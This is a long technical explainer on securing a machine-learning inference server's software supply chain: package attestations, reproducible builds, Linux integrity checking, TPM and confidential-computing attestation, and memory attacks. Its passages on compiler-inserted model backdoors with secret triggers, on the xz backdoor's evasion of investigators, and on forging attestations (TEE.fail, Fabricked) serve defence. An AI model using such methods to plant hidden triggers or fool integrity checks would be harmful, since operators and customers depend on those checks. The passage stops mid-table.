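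SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for judging how much to trust a provenance record. At its first build level, the record exists but may have no signature. At the second, a hosted build service generates and signs it. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent the build's own instructions from accessing the signing key. A higher level makes a false record harder to produce but doesn't make the source trustworthy. If someone tells a Level 3 service to build from a lookalike repository, the service can produce an accurate, well-protected record of a malicious build. After the March attack, LiteLLM had listed SLSA provenance among its plans.

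Many packages have no attestation to check. PyPI began accepting attestations in November 2024, and according to its review of 2025, about 17% of that year's uploads had one. An operator who rejected every package without one would have trouble assembling a working server. It is more practical to record which packages normally have attestations and which repositories they come from, then investigate if a new release of one of these packages lacks an attestation or comes from a different repository.

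In December 2024, attackers published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, and such a rule would have raised suspicion about only two of them. PyPI's investigation found that the first two, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, came from the project's own release workflow. They had valid attestations, much as the malicious LiteLLM images later had valid signatures. The attackers then used an old upload token to publish 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, which had no attestations.

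### Waiting before an upgrade

A waiting period means the operator adopts a release only after it has been public for a set time, such as a week. The installer ignores files uploaded to PyPI after a cut-off date. In uv the setting is `exclude-newer`, and in pip it is `--uploaded-prior-to`.

Even a one-day wait would have kept out every malicious LiteLLM release of 2026. The user doesn't have to recognise the malware or know how the project makes its releases, which is an advantage over an attestation. But someone else has to find the problem before the wait ends. A one-week wait would not have been enough for the xz backdoor of 2024, which went unnoticed for about five weeks.

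If everyone waited, nobody might be left to discover the malware. The October attack is somewhat reassuring, because security companies that examine new releases found it within minutes. In March, however, a user whose computer had crashed raised the first alarm. If the attackers had tested their startup file properly, the malicious versions might have stayed on PyPI much longer, and a short wait might not have helped.

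Waiting also delays security fixes. In 2026, LiteLLM 1.83.7 fixed a flaw in the code that checks users' API keys. A server with a strict two-week wait would have kept the flaw for two weeks after the fix came out. LiteLLM has since warned that a public fix can show attackers how to exploit servers that haven't upgraded, and it plans to distribute its most urgent fixes privately first. Operators therefore need a way to make exceptions. A sensible exception would let a named security fix through early if someone has compared its contents with the public source.

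### What the malicious packages did

Most of these attackers wanted credentials. The March version of LiteLLM searched for cloud passwords, SSH keys (which give access to other servers), database passwords and similar secrets, then encrypted them and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. It could also spread through Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. The October version also searched for saved browser logins and the authentication files of coding assistants such as Codex and Claude. Help Net Security, citing Wiz's research, reported that the attackers began testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after the data left the victims' systems, to see which AI models they could use. Such access lets a thief run expensive models at the victim's expense.

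According to PyTorch's notice, the torchtriton package collected SSH keys and other files from users' home directories and hid the data in DNS queries, the messages computers use to look up internet addresses.

TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware* quotes the founder of Ultralytics confirming that versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 of its library contained code for mining cryptocurrency. Mining uses the victim's processor, so an operator might notice the unexplained load, whereas malware that steals credentials can finish in seconds.

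On 11 May 2026, Aikido Security discovered that attackers had published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main index for JavaScript, and of two packages on PyPI. One of the PyPI packages was mistralai, the client library for Mistral AI's models. The malicious code in version 2.4.6 ran when a program imported the library. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs that library. Attackers also published a malicious release of lightning, a framework for training models, in 2026.

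None of these packages is known to have changed a matrix product or any other numerical result. The October version of LiteLLM could have been used to do so later, because it checked every hour for more code to run. When researchers at the security company Socket looked on 21 October, the file meant to direct the package to that code was empty.

In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training jobs. Checking public packages would not have stopped the intern, who already had access to the company's systems. Similar interference through a package could be hard to notice. Stolen credentials are often discovered when someone uses them, but a slightly worse model looks much like the result of an ordinary bug. The lack of known cases involving packages is therefore only weak evidence that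 nobody has tried.

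## Checking that a binary matches its source

Anyone can open a wheel and read its Python files, but a compiled library such as OpenBLAS is about 40 megabytes of machine code that almost nobody can review. To check whether it came from the published source, someone other than the publisher compiles that source again and compares the two files. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that compiling the same source in the same specified environment always gives the same binary, bit for bit. The check takes extra compiling time, but only once per release and on a machine other than the server.

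### How a rebuild works

Suppose an operator wants to check the OpenBLAS package in Debian, a Linux distribution. The rebuild has five steps:

1. Fix the source. The rebuilder downloads exactly the source files and patches that the publisher used and checks their hashes.
2. Recreate the environment, with the same versions of the compiler and supporting libraries, the same options and often the same directory names. Debian saves the package versions for each build in a `.buildinfo` file.
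3. Build on a machine that the publisher doesn't control.
4. Compare the hashes of the two binaries. If they match, the check is over.
5. If they differ, find the cause of every difference. A tool called diffoscope helps by unpacking both files, layer by layer, and showing where their contents differ.

If an intruder had altered the binary on the publisher's build machine, its hash would differ from the rebuilder's unless the intruder had also reached the rebuilder's machine. Several independent rebuilders are therefore better than one. Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, counted five or six rebuilding services for Debian and asked for more, so that users wouldn't have to trust his alone. Debian users can run `debian-repro-status`, without compiling anything, to list the installed packages that the rebuilders could not reproduce. In Levsen's example, there were 60 out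 of 2,268.

The last step takes the most judgement because most differences are harmless. Levsen names timestamps and directory paths as the usual causes. If a build tool writes the current date into a file, the hash changes with every build. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) attributes to such dates about 15% of the failures to reproduce a build in Nix, a package manager that builds software from exact descriptions of its inputs. Many tools now avoid the problem by reading a fixed date from a variable called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`. Removing harmless differences this way is safer than getting used to them, because a malicious change is easy to overlook among hundreds of harmless ones.

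### Why numerical libraries differ between builds

Large numerical packages can differ between builds for many ordinary reasons. In May 2026, Debian (2026) dropped a compiler option that made three of PyTorch's libraries different after every build by putting a random identifier in their debugging information. Two days later, it made a script process files of GPU code in a fixed order. A 2023 patch had already stopped PyTorch from recording the directory where it was built. Each of these problems is enough to change the hash, though none affects the result of a matrix product.

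Processor-specific code causes more trouble. Cournoyer (2021), in *openblas builds not reproducible on different x86_64 machines*, compiled OpenBLAS for Guix, another Linux distribution, on an old Intel Core 2 processor and on one of the project's build servers. The results differed in many places, although an OpenBLAS file with routines for many processors should in principle be the same whichever machine compiles it.

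Ludovic Courtès, another Guix developer, later compared the copies from the project's two build farms. The copies listed the same functions in the same order, but one file was 102,400 bytes larger. One routine for Skylake-X, a family of Intel processors with AVX-512 vector instructions, took up 455 bytes in one copy and 1,645 in the other. Courtès didn't find the cause, and the bug report was still open in November 2025.

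Differences like this can affect the arithmetic. The changelog *openblas 0.3.13+ds-3+deb11u1 source package in Debian*, on the software-hosting site Launchpad, describes a version of OpenBLAS that multiplied double-precision matrices incorrectly on AVX-512 machines if the package had been built on older hardware. Debian fixed the fault in June 2023. Hashes and signatures could not have revealed it, but rebuilding the package on a newer processor would probably have produced a different file and given someone a reason to investigate.

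Some libraries also tune themselves during the build. ATLAS, an older BLAS implementation, times several versions of a routine on the build machine and keeps the fastest. Small variations in timing can change the choice, so even two builds on one machine may differ. To reproduce such a library, the rebuilder has to save the choices from the original build and reuse them.

Rebuilding PyTorch with GPU support can take hours because the compiler has to translate its kernels separately for each GPU architecture the package supports. The build instructions list these architectures, and a rebuilder who uses the wrong list gets a different binary. The list for Debian's GPU version of PyTorch grew from three architectures in January 2024 to seven in February 2025. A rebuild can also run out of memory. In 2023, Debian had to import a fix for a case in which NVIDIA's compiler used too much of it.

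### Results for NumPy, OpenBLAS and PyTorch

Debian packages go through two kinds of test. Levsen's service, reproduce.debian.net, recreates the original build environment as closely as possible to check the files that Debian distributes. Variation tests change the environment on purpose to find builds sensitive to it. A package that fails a variation test may still be reproducible in its original environment.

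Overall reproducibility rates are high. In May 2026, Levsen's service reproduced 97.2% of the x86 packages in forky, Debian's next release, and 95.6% of those in trixie, the current one. It reproduced only 82.7% of trixie's security updates, although that group was small, with 15 failing source packages. The lower rate is awkward because operators tend to install security updates in a hurry. In Nix, between 69% and 91% of packages were reproducible from 2017 to 2023.

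The results for numerical software are less consistent. In variation tests by the Reproducible Builds project, NumPy 2.2.4 was not reproducible on x86 processors in April 2025 or on Arm processors that August.

According to Reproducible Builds' *build history of openblas on armhf*, OpenBLAS 0.3.21 failed its test on 32-bit Arm on 21 December 2022 and passed three days later. One successful rebuild therefore doesn't prove that a package will always build the same way. By October 2023, Reproducible Builds had excluded OpenBLAS from its x86 tests.

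Since spring 2026, Debian has blocked new packages that don't build reproducibly from entering its testing distribution, along with existing packages that used to build reproducibly but no longer do. Debian recorded that OpenBLAS 0.3.34 entered testing on 24 September, but this doesn't prove that it builds reproducibly, because the rule doesn't yet apply to old packages that were never reproducible, and maintainers can ask for exceptions.

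PyTorch 2.6.0 passed an x86 test by the Reproducible Builds project in March 2025. A random identifier later made builds of version 2.12.0 differ until Debian removed it, so a single compiler option can change whether a package builds reproducibly.

A successful Debian rebuild is good evidence about Debian's own binary, but it provides no evidence about the NumPy or PyTorch wheel that an operator installs from PyPI. The wheels contain different files, built with other compilers and options. These files include the OpenBLAS library in NumPy's wheel. Debian also patches PyTorch and leaves out some of its bundled code.

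Google runs a rebuilding service for PyPI and two other package indexes. *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Suozzo, 2025) explains that the service works out the build instructions automatically, rebuilds the package and publishes a signed provenance attestation if the result matches the published package. The two don't have to be bit-for-bit identical, because the service first removes differences that Google considers harmless, such as those caused by archive compression. This allows more packages to pass, but users have to trust Google's decision about what to ignore.

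Google's *OSS Rebuild* does not attest to a package containing code that is missing from the project's public repository. The malicious LiteLLM packages contained such code. The service's main weakness is its limited coverage. It includes only the most popular packages, and Google's example, absl-py, consists of Python code, which is far easier to rebuild than a wheel full of compiled libraries. The command `oss-rebuild list pypi numpy` shows which versions of NumPy have been rebuilt, if any. A version may be missing because its rebuild failed for a harmless reason, so its absence is not a sign of tampering.

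*AROMA+* (2026) cites a study of six software ecosystems in which Benedetti and colleagues found that modest changes to configuration and tools could make nearly all packages reproducible. But OpenBLAS may need more than that, because experienced developers couldn't explain why their copies differed.

### When the release archive differs from the repository

A matching rebuild links a binary to particular source files, but these may not be the files that other developers reviewed. Developers usually work in a Git repository, while Linux distributions often build from an archive that the project publishes for each release. The archive can legitimately contain extra files, such as generated scripts that adapt the build to different machines.

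In 2024 an attacker exploited this gap in xz, a compression package found on most Linux systems. Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that SSH logins on a Debian test system were taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz's library, liblzma, and reported it in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of the library contained code that intercepted part of SSH's check of login keys, probably to give the attacker access.

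Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The line that activated it during a build was only in the release archives, so only a library built from an archive could contain the backdoor. If Debian's rebuilders had started from the archive, as Debian's own build did, they would have reproduced the malicious binary and reported success.

Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra line, which was in a build file called `build-to-host.m4`. The repository didn't use this file, so a reviewer might have mistaken it for another harmless generated file. But it was a modified copy of a standard component, and comparing it with the original would have exposed the change.

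Another approach is to build the library from both sources and compare the results. Malka, who studies reproducible builds, has described how Nix could do this. However, the builds have to run in an environment that the attacker targeted. The xz script added the backdoor only on x86 Linux, with particular build tools, and only during the build of a Debian or RPM package (the format used by Red Hat and others). Otherwise, both libraries would have been clean and the comparison would have found nothing. Freund suspected that the attacker added the packaging condition to hinder investigators. Because of that condition, building the archive once as a Debian package and once outside Debian's packaging system would also have produced suspiciously different libraries.

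Suozzo says that OSS Rebuild's monitoring can detect unusual activity during a build, even from sophisticated backdoors like the one in xz. That is plausible for xz because its build ran code hidden in a test file, but an attacker who knows about the monitoring can try to make the build look normal.

Freund thought the developer who committed the malicious files was probably involved in the attack. If that developer had also put the line that activated them in the repository, the archive would have matched the repository and every rebuild would have matched the binary. A rebuild can confirm that a binary came from the source reviewers read, but it can't detect malicious code in that source.

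### Compilers that change what they compile

A rebuild normally uses the publisher's compiler, so it can't detect a change that this compiler makes. Ken Thompson described the problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He imagined a compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. When it compiles its own source, it also copies all of its malicious code into the new compiler. The attacker can then delete that code from the compiler's source, because the existing binary will pass it on. Everyone who starts with that binary gets matching rebuilds, even though the backdoor no longer appears in any source code.

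David A. Wheeler developed a reply called diverse double-compiling. It uses a second compiler, T, that is unlikely to contain the same backdoor. If A is the suspect compiler's binary and S is its source, the method works as follows:

1. Compile S with A and confirm that the result is identical to A.
2. Compile S with T. The result, X, has different instructions from A because T generates code differently, but it should behave as S specifies.
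3. Compile S with X to produce Y.
4. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

If A matches its source, A and X are two builds of the same program, so they should produce the same output when they compile S, and Y will be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, A will insert it into its output but X won't, so Y will differ from A. T can be slow or old, but it must compile S correctly, and the compilation of S must be deterministic. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler applied the method to GCC, the compiler that builds much of Linux.

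Outsiders can't check all of NVIDIA's compiler this way because they don't have all the source. The closed part includes `ptxas`, the program that translates PTX into native GPU instructions. Triton also uses `ptxas`, so a closed program does part of the compiling even when a kernel's source code is open.

Machine-learning compilers are a different target because they translate the model itself. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues showed in *ImpNet* (2022) that a malicious compiler could insert a backdoor into a model whose training data and weights were clean. The compiled model behaved normally unless its input contained a secret trigger, which ordinary tests were very unlikely to include. A rebuild could detect this attack, because a clean copy of the compiler would produce a different executable from the same model.

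*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes an attack that a rebuild would not detect, because it works with official, unmodified compilers. The attacker prepares the model to magnify the tiny rounding differences that can arise when a compiler reorders and combines calculations. The backdoor trigger worked no better than chance before compilation, but worked every time afterwards.

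In this case the compiler is genuine, the hashes match and a second build can produce the same executable. The harm comes from the weights, but tests of the uncompiled model won't show it. Operators should therefore run their safety tests on the compiled model they will deploy. Comparing its outputs with the original's can also reveal accidental compiler errors, but it will expose this attack only if a test input contains the trigger.

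### Libraries without public source

On the example server, most of the matrix multiplication may happen in cuBLAS, which nobody outside NVIDIA can rebuild. Intel MKL is also closed source. NVIDIA has published the source of its Linux kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system, but not the rest of the driver or the GPU firmware.

For a closed library, the vendor's signature or published hash shows only that the file is the one the vendor released. Customers can also compare hashes with one another. If someone has given one customer a special copy of cuBLAS, its hash will differ from everyone else's for the same version and platform. PyPI's published hashes make this comparison easy for the cuBLAS packages it hosts, but a test version that NVIDIA sends privately to one customer has no public hash to compare against. The comparison also can't detect a malicious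 file that every customer received.

The remaining option is to test what the library does. An operator can compare its matrix products with those of an open implementation, allowing for differences in rounding. The operator can also run the library on an isolated machine and record which files it opens and whether it contacts the network. If it reads SSH keys, for example, the operator needs to find out why immediately.

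Such tests can miss code that runs only under particular conditions. The xz backdoor stayed inactive if the `LD_DEBUG` variable was set, so using that variable to log the library's behaviour would have disabled the backdoor. It is therefore worth repeating the tests with the server's normal settings and observing the process from outside, for example by recording its network traffic on another machine.

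An operator who finds these checks too weak can use more open software. NVIDIA's CUTLASS is an open-source library for matrix multiplication, although its code still has to pass through `ptxas` and the driver. AMD publishes the source of both its BLAS library, rocBLAS, and the compiler that builds it, so outsiders can at least try to rebuild the library. Switching to AMD would mean replacing all eight GPUs in the example server, which few operators would do for this reason alone.

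## Verifying files at load and proving it to others

An approved file can still change on the server's disk before the server loads it. The operator can hash the whole file again at each start, but this takes time for large files, and someone could change the file between the hash and the read. Linux can avoid this problem by checking each piece of a file as that piece is read from disk. A server can also send a customer or another machine signed evidence of what it loaded, which is called remote attestation.

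### Hash trees

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets a program check one piece of a file without reading the rest. Take a file with four blocks, A, B, C and D, and let H be a cryptographic hash function. The operator hashes each block, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two pairs together to get the root hash:

root = H( H( H(A), H(B) ), H( H(C), H(D) ) )

To check block C later, a program hashes it and combines the result with the stored hash of D. It hashes that pair, combines the result with the stored hash for A and B, and hashes once more. If the final value equals the root hash, C is unchanged. An attacker who alters C can also alter the stored hashes to match, but doing so changes the root. The operator therefore has to protect only the root hash, which is 32 bytes long with SHA-256.

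Linux puts more than two hashes in each group. It usually divides the data into blocks of 4,096 bytes, so one block has room for 128 hashes. An example in the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* has 32,768 data blocks, or 128 MiB. Their hashes fill 256 hash blocks, the hashes of those fill two more, and the last two hashes go into a single root block. If the blocks at each level are numbered from 0, Linux checks data block 20,000 like this:

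1. It hashes the data block and compares the result with entry 32 of hash block 156.
2. It hashes that hash block and compares the result with entry 28 of hash block 1 on the next level.
3. It hashes that block too and compares the result with entry 1 of the root block.
4. It hashes the root block and compares the result with the trusted root hash.

To check one data block in a 128 MiB file, Linux reads that block and three hash blocks, a total of 16 KiB, instead of the whole file. Larger files need few extra steps. For the 140 GB of weights on the example server, checking a data block takes four hash blocks instead of three. The whole hash tree for those weights takes up about 1.1 GB.

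### Checking files as Linux reads them

Linux has two mechanisms based on hash trees. The first, dm-verity, protects a whole read-only disk partition. Linux checks each block's hash when reading the block from disk into memory, and by default the read fails if the hash is wrong. An administrator can instead make Linux log the error and continue, restart the machine or halt it. Another option checks each block only the first time Linux reads it. This saves work on slow machines but, according to the Linux kernel documentation, misses tampering with the disk while the system is running.

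Any update to the partition requires a new tree and a new root hash. This suits a server that receives all its software as one image, but not one where administrators install packages individually.

fs-verity protects individual files on a writable disk by giving each one its own hash tree and making its contents permanently read-only. According to *fs-verity* in the Linux kernel documentation, Linux checks the data each time it reads it from the disk, so malicious disk firmware can't supply the correct data once and altered data later. A program can also get the file's digest, a hash computed partly from the tree's root, almost instantly, even for a very large file.

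A model server normally reads all its weights at startup, so fs-verity hashes as much data as a separate check would, but does it during loading. At 2 GB per second, a plausible speed for one processor core, hashing 140 GB would take 70 seconds, and several cores can share the work. Loading may also slow down because fs-verity doesn't support direct I/O, which some programs use to load weights without going through the page cache. Linux uses ordinary reads instead.

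On its own, fs-verity doesn't check whether a file is the right one. Anyone who can write to the directory can delete a library and put another file there under the same name, with a valid Merkle tree. A trusted program therefore has to compare the file's digest with an approved value or verify a signature on it.

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), another part of Linux, hashes files when programs first access them. The administrator's policy determines which files IMA covers and what it does with the hashes. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, IMA can add them to a measurement log for an outside verifier or to the system's own audit log. It can also appraise a file, comparing it with a stored hash or signature and denying access if they don't match.

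Signatures are safer than hashes for appraisal. If the policy allows changes to a file, Linux updates the stored hash after each change, so an intruder's edited library would get a matching hash. The intruder can't produce a matching signature if the signing key is on another machine. But appraisal doesn't check the file's name, so it would accept an old signed version with a known flaw in place of the current library. A verifier who reads the measurement log can notice the old version.

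Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE) controls which files can run, and relies on dm-verity and fs-verity for the hashing. Its policy might allow only programs and libraries from a dm-verity partition with a particular root hash. The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* recommends it for machines with a fixed purpose whose owner builds all the software, and a dedicated model server nearly fits that description. New policies must be signed, so an intruder with administrator rights can't simply install one that allows everything. The intruder may still be able to switch IPE to permissive mode, which logs violations without blocking them, but the audit log records the switch.

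| Mechanism | What it covers | When it checks | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| dm-verity | a whole read-only partition | when Linux reads a block from disk | blocks a bad read; can log, restart or halt instead |
| fs-verity | individual read-only files | when Linux reads data from disk | blocks a bad read |
| IMA measurement and audit | files selected by the policy | at first access | records the hash |
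| IMA appraisal | files selected by the policy | at first access | denies access if the file doesn't match |
| IPE | programs, libraries and kernel modules | when Linux loads them to run | blocks, or only logs in permissive mode |

On the example server, the operator could put the operating system, driver and Python packages on one dm-verity partition and the weights on another. IPE could then block programs and libraries stored anywhere else from running, while IMA kept a record for outsiders. Once the files are in memory, these measures add no noticeable work to a request.

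### From startup to the verifier's decision

The server's own kernel performs all these checks, so an altered kernel could skip them. Measured boot addresses this by recording which kernel started. It usually relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that is either a separate chip or part of the processor's firmware. The TPM has registers called PCRs, which start at a fixed value when the machine powers on. Software can't write a chosen value to the registers used for startup. It can only extend them, which combines the old value with a new measurement:

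new value = H(old value, measurement)

Each stage of startup hashes the next stage and extends a register with the hash before running that stage. For example, the firmware measures the boot loader, and the boot loader measures the kernel. IMA then does the same for files, normally in PCR 10. Its first measurement is a hash of PCRs 0 to 9, which hold the record of startup.

Suppose the server loads two approved libraries with hashes *a* and *b*, then a malicious one with hash *m*. If PCR 10 starts at 0 and we leave out the startup measurement, its value becomes H(H(H(0, *a*), *b*), *m*). If an intruder deletes *m* from the log, recomputing the value from the remaining entries gives H(H(0, *a*), *b*), which doesn't match the register. The intruder can extend the register again but can't feasibly return it to the value it held before *m* was added.

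Remote attestation lets someone outside the server check this record:

1. The verifier sends the server a new random number.
2. The TPM signs the PCR values and the random number with a key that is supposed never to leave it. The signed report is called a quote.
3. The server returns the quote with its measurement log.
4. The verifier checks the signature and confirms, usually through a certificate from the manufacturer, that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. The random number shows that the quote is not an old one.
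5. The verifier recomputes the PCR value from the log, as the Linux-IMA Wiki demonstrates, and compares it with the value in the quote.
6. It compares each entry in the log with a list of acceptable software and decides whether to trust the server.

A rejection gives little protection if the verifier only logs it. The verifier needs to act on it, for example by withholding the key that decrypts the model's weights or by keeping customers' requests away from the server.

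The verifier needs the whole log because the final PCR value alone is hard to predict. Two healthy servers can load the same libraries in different orders and end up with different values. Kexec, a quick restart that loads a new kernel without resetting the hardware, can also cause false alarms. The PCRs keep their old values, so the verifier needs the logs from before and after the restart. According to the IMA documentation, measurements that Linux makes between loading the new kernel and starting it can be missing from the log, and then the log won't match the PCR values.

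The TPM itself can have flaws. In August 2026 TechSpot reported two serious ones in AMD's TPM code. One came from reference code published by the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard. Fixed firmware was already available, but machine owners had to install it.

### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

With an ordinary TPM, a cloud customer still has to trust the cloud provider, whose software controls the machine and can read its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to remove the need for that trust. It encrypts part of the server's memory and keeps other software out, including the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines). A TEE can also produce a signed attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*).

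Intel's older technology, SGX, protects part of a program. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is more practical for a large inference stack. When a confidential virtual machine of this kind starts, the processor's trusted components measure its initial contents. They later sign a report containing that measurement, the processor's security version and a value the requester chose, such as a random number from the verifier.

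The initial contents usually include the virtual machine's firmware and can include its kernel, but not gigabytes of Python packages and libraries. The operator can cover these by putting the dm-verity root hash on the kernel's command line and including that line in the measurement. Changing one byte of OpenBLAS would then require a different root hash, which would change the measurement in the signed report. If an attacker changed the library without updating the root hash, reads of the altered block would fail.

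The GPU needs its own attestation. NVIDIA data-centre GPUs with a confidential-computing mode, starting with the H100, can sign a report about their firmware and security settings. The verifier checks NVIDIA's certificate for the signing key and compares the report's measurements with values NVIDIA publishes. If the example server used H100s, the verifier would need at least nine reports, one for the virtual machine and one for each GPU.

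A GPU's report doesn't cover the matrix-multiplication kernels, because the driver loads those later. The evidence for the kernels comes from the virtual machine, whose measured disk contains cuBLAS and the driver. The verifier also relies on software in the virtual machine to confirm that the GPU reports come from the GPUs the virtual machine is using. If the virtual machine's report is false, eight genuine GPU reports don't make the server trustworthy.

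### A public list of acceptable software

A verifier who receives a genuine measurement still has to know whether it belongs to acceptable software. An operator checking its own servers can compare the measurement with hashes from its own builds, but a customer usually can't. Asking the operator for the right value doesn't help much, because the operator could run a special version that records that customer's requests and give the customer that version's measurement.

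A public log of software versions makes it harder to hide a special version meant for one user, because everyone can see the same list. Apple uses one for Private Cloud Compute, a service it introduced in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. The user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested software appears in the log. To run a special version for one user, Apple would have to add it to the log, where others could find it.

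Apple also promised to publish the software images for outside researchers to examine. It had up to 90 days to do so after a version appeared in the log, or less if a relevant update came out sooner. A harmful version could therefore handle requests before researchers could inspect it, but Apple couldn't later deny having listed it.

Logs of this kind are usually hash trees too. If the tree is binary, 20 hashes are enough to prove that one version is among about a million entries. Another short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Users or independent monitors also have to compare root hashes, because an operator could otherwise show one person a different log from everyone else's.

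The log keeps old entries, so versions with known flaws stay on it. The verifier needs a separate rule for rejecting these versions, or an attacker could run one with a valid attestation. For a Linux inference server, the rule should cover the combination of kernel, driver, GPU firmware and application image, because a fix in one may depend on a change in another.

### Code and settings that the measurements miss

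IPE could approve the interpreter without checking the script it runs, because the interpreter reads Python files as data. Wu (2025), in *[GIT PULL] IPE update for 6.19*, submitted a change that lets an interpreter have Linux check a script before running it. The interpreter's code has to request this check, so updating Linux alone doesn't protect an existing version of Python.

Keeping Python files on a dm-verity partition works better, because Linux checks every block there, whether it contains code or data, including saved bytecode and `.pth` files. The interpreter can still read a script from a writable directory, so the operator has to restrict where Python looks for modules and prevent users from giving it commands directly.

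A measurement of the original disk image doesn't cover kernels that Triton or `torch.compile` creates after startup. The Linux kernel documentation says IPE can't verify code generated directly in memory. If a compiler writes a CPU library to a writable cache, a strict IPE policy will block the library, and the server may fail. GPU instructions can avoid the check because Linux treats them as data when a program passes them to the driver. An operator can fill the compiler's cache in advance, include it in the measured image, and turn off later compilation. This works best if the server handles a limited range of matrix shapes, since a new shape may need a new kernel.

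Environment variables and other settings can change what approved code does without changing its measurement. For example, a setting can make the code log customers' requests. Settings that never change can go into the measured image. If an operator supplies settings later, a small trusted program can hash them and extend the result into a register before the server reads them. The verifier then needs a list of acceptable settings as well as acceptable software. Secrets such as passwords don't belong in this record, but it can include the rules for how the server uses them.

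None of these mechanisms detects every change in memory after the check. The IMA documentation puts such attacks out of scope, and dm-verity and fs-verity don't recheck data that Linux has already read into the page cache. The Copy Fail flaw let attackers alter files there, so an attestation could list the correct library while the server ran an altered one. A new quote wouldn't help if the server signed the same old measurements again.

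Even a complete and accurate attestation only identifies the code. If an operator had put the malicious LiteLLM package into an approved image, the server would have attested to that image correctly.

### Attacks on the signing hardware

An attestation also depends on hardware keeping its signing key secret. In 2025 several research teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat this protection cheaply using interposers, small devices that sit between a memory module and the motherboard. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a cost of $50 to $1,000 for the devices used in two of these attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM.

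WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, observed encrypted memory. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirected memory accesses to get around the protection. KU Leuven says the Battering RAM device cost less than 50 euros and required only limited physical access to the motherboard. Both attacks worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to DDR5, the memory that current servers use. The researchers built their equipment for less than $1,000 and extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own status check listed as fully up to date. The attack worked because server processors always encrypt the same data in the same memory location to the same result. Chuang and colleagues say Intel accepted this step back from its earlier design for personal computers in order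 to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

With the stolen key, they could sign reports for software running without any protection. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own and passed GPU attestation with a language-model application outside a TEE. A verifier can't detect such a forgery by checking the signature, because the signature is valid. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that NVIDIA's GPU protection uses the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor, so breaking one also breaks the other.

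Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left its earlier statement on physical attacks unchanged. In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said an integrity mode on newer Xeon processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and advised users to check how well a platform is physically protected. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, about an attack reported by researchers from KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham.

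AMD has nevertheless fixed one physical attack that it considered out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a way to run unauthorised code on the security processor that SEV-SNP depends on. The company released updated firmware for its main server processors in November and December 2025 and published the bulletin in August 2026. A firmware update can't help with TEE.fail in the same way. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode, the updatable instructions inside them.

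The reply that physical attacks are out of scope is reasonable for a company that uses its own servers in a guarded building. It is much less reassuring for a customer who rents a GPU from an unknown host, because the host has physical access. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that the server is in a secure data centre, or accepting reports only from specific processors known to be in one. Some blockchain services have begun to do this. The customer must still trust whoever confirms the location, so attestation can't completely replace trust in the operator.

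An attack called Fabricked, from researchers at ETH Zurich, requires no physical access. Tom's Hardware reported that it let a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP and forge their attestation reports. It exploited how the processor sets up its internal memory connections during startup, and it worked every time in the researchers' tests. This is a more serious failure than the physical attacks because SEV-SNP is meant to keep out a malicious host.

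## Checking code and weights in memory while the model runs

A library can pass every check when it loads and still be changed afterwards. In a 2024 attack called FrameFlip, Li and colleagues changed one bit of OpenBLAS's matrix-multiplication code in the page cache. The average accuracy of three image classifiers that used the library fell from 73.68% to 0% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack did not alter the weights, the Python code or the library file on disk.

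### One bit in OpenBLAS

FrameFlip relies on Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips. A chip stores bits as electric charge in rows of cells, and reading one row repeatedly in quick succession can drain charge from the neighbouring rows until a bit flips. The program doing the reading needs no permission to write to the affected row, and Linux doesn't detect the change.

The bit was part of a conditional jump, an instruction that makes the processor take one of two paths depending on a test. On x86 processors, "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by a single bit, so one flip makes the program take the wrong path every time. Both instructions are valid, so the program can keep running without a crash or a warning.

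To find out which branch instructions mattered, Li and colleagues built copies of the library, each with one branch reversed, and measured how accurate image classifiers were with each copy. They compared 116 branches on ten tasks, which combined four datasets with four network designs. Nine branches ranked first or second for damage in all ten tasks, so the damage depended much more on the library than on the model.

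| Dataset | Classes | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
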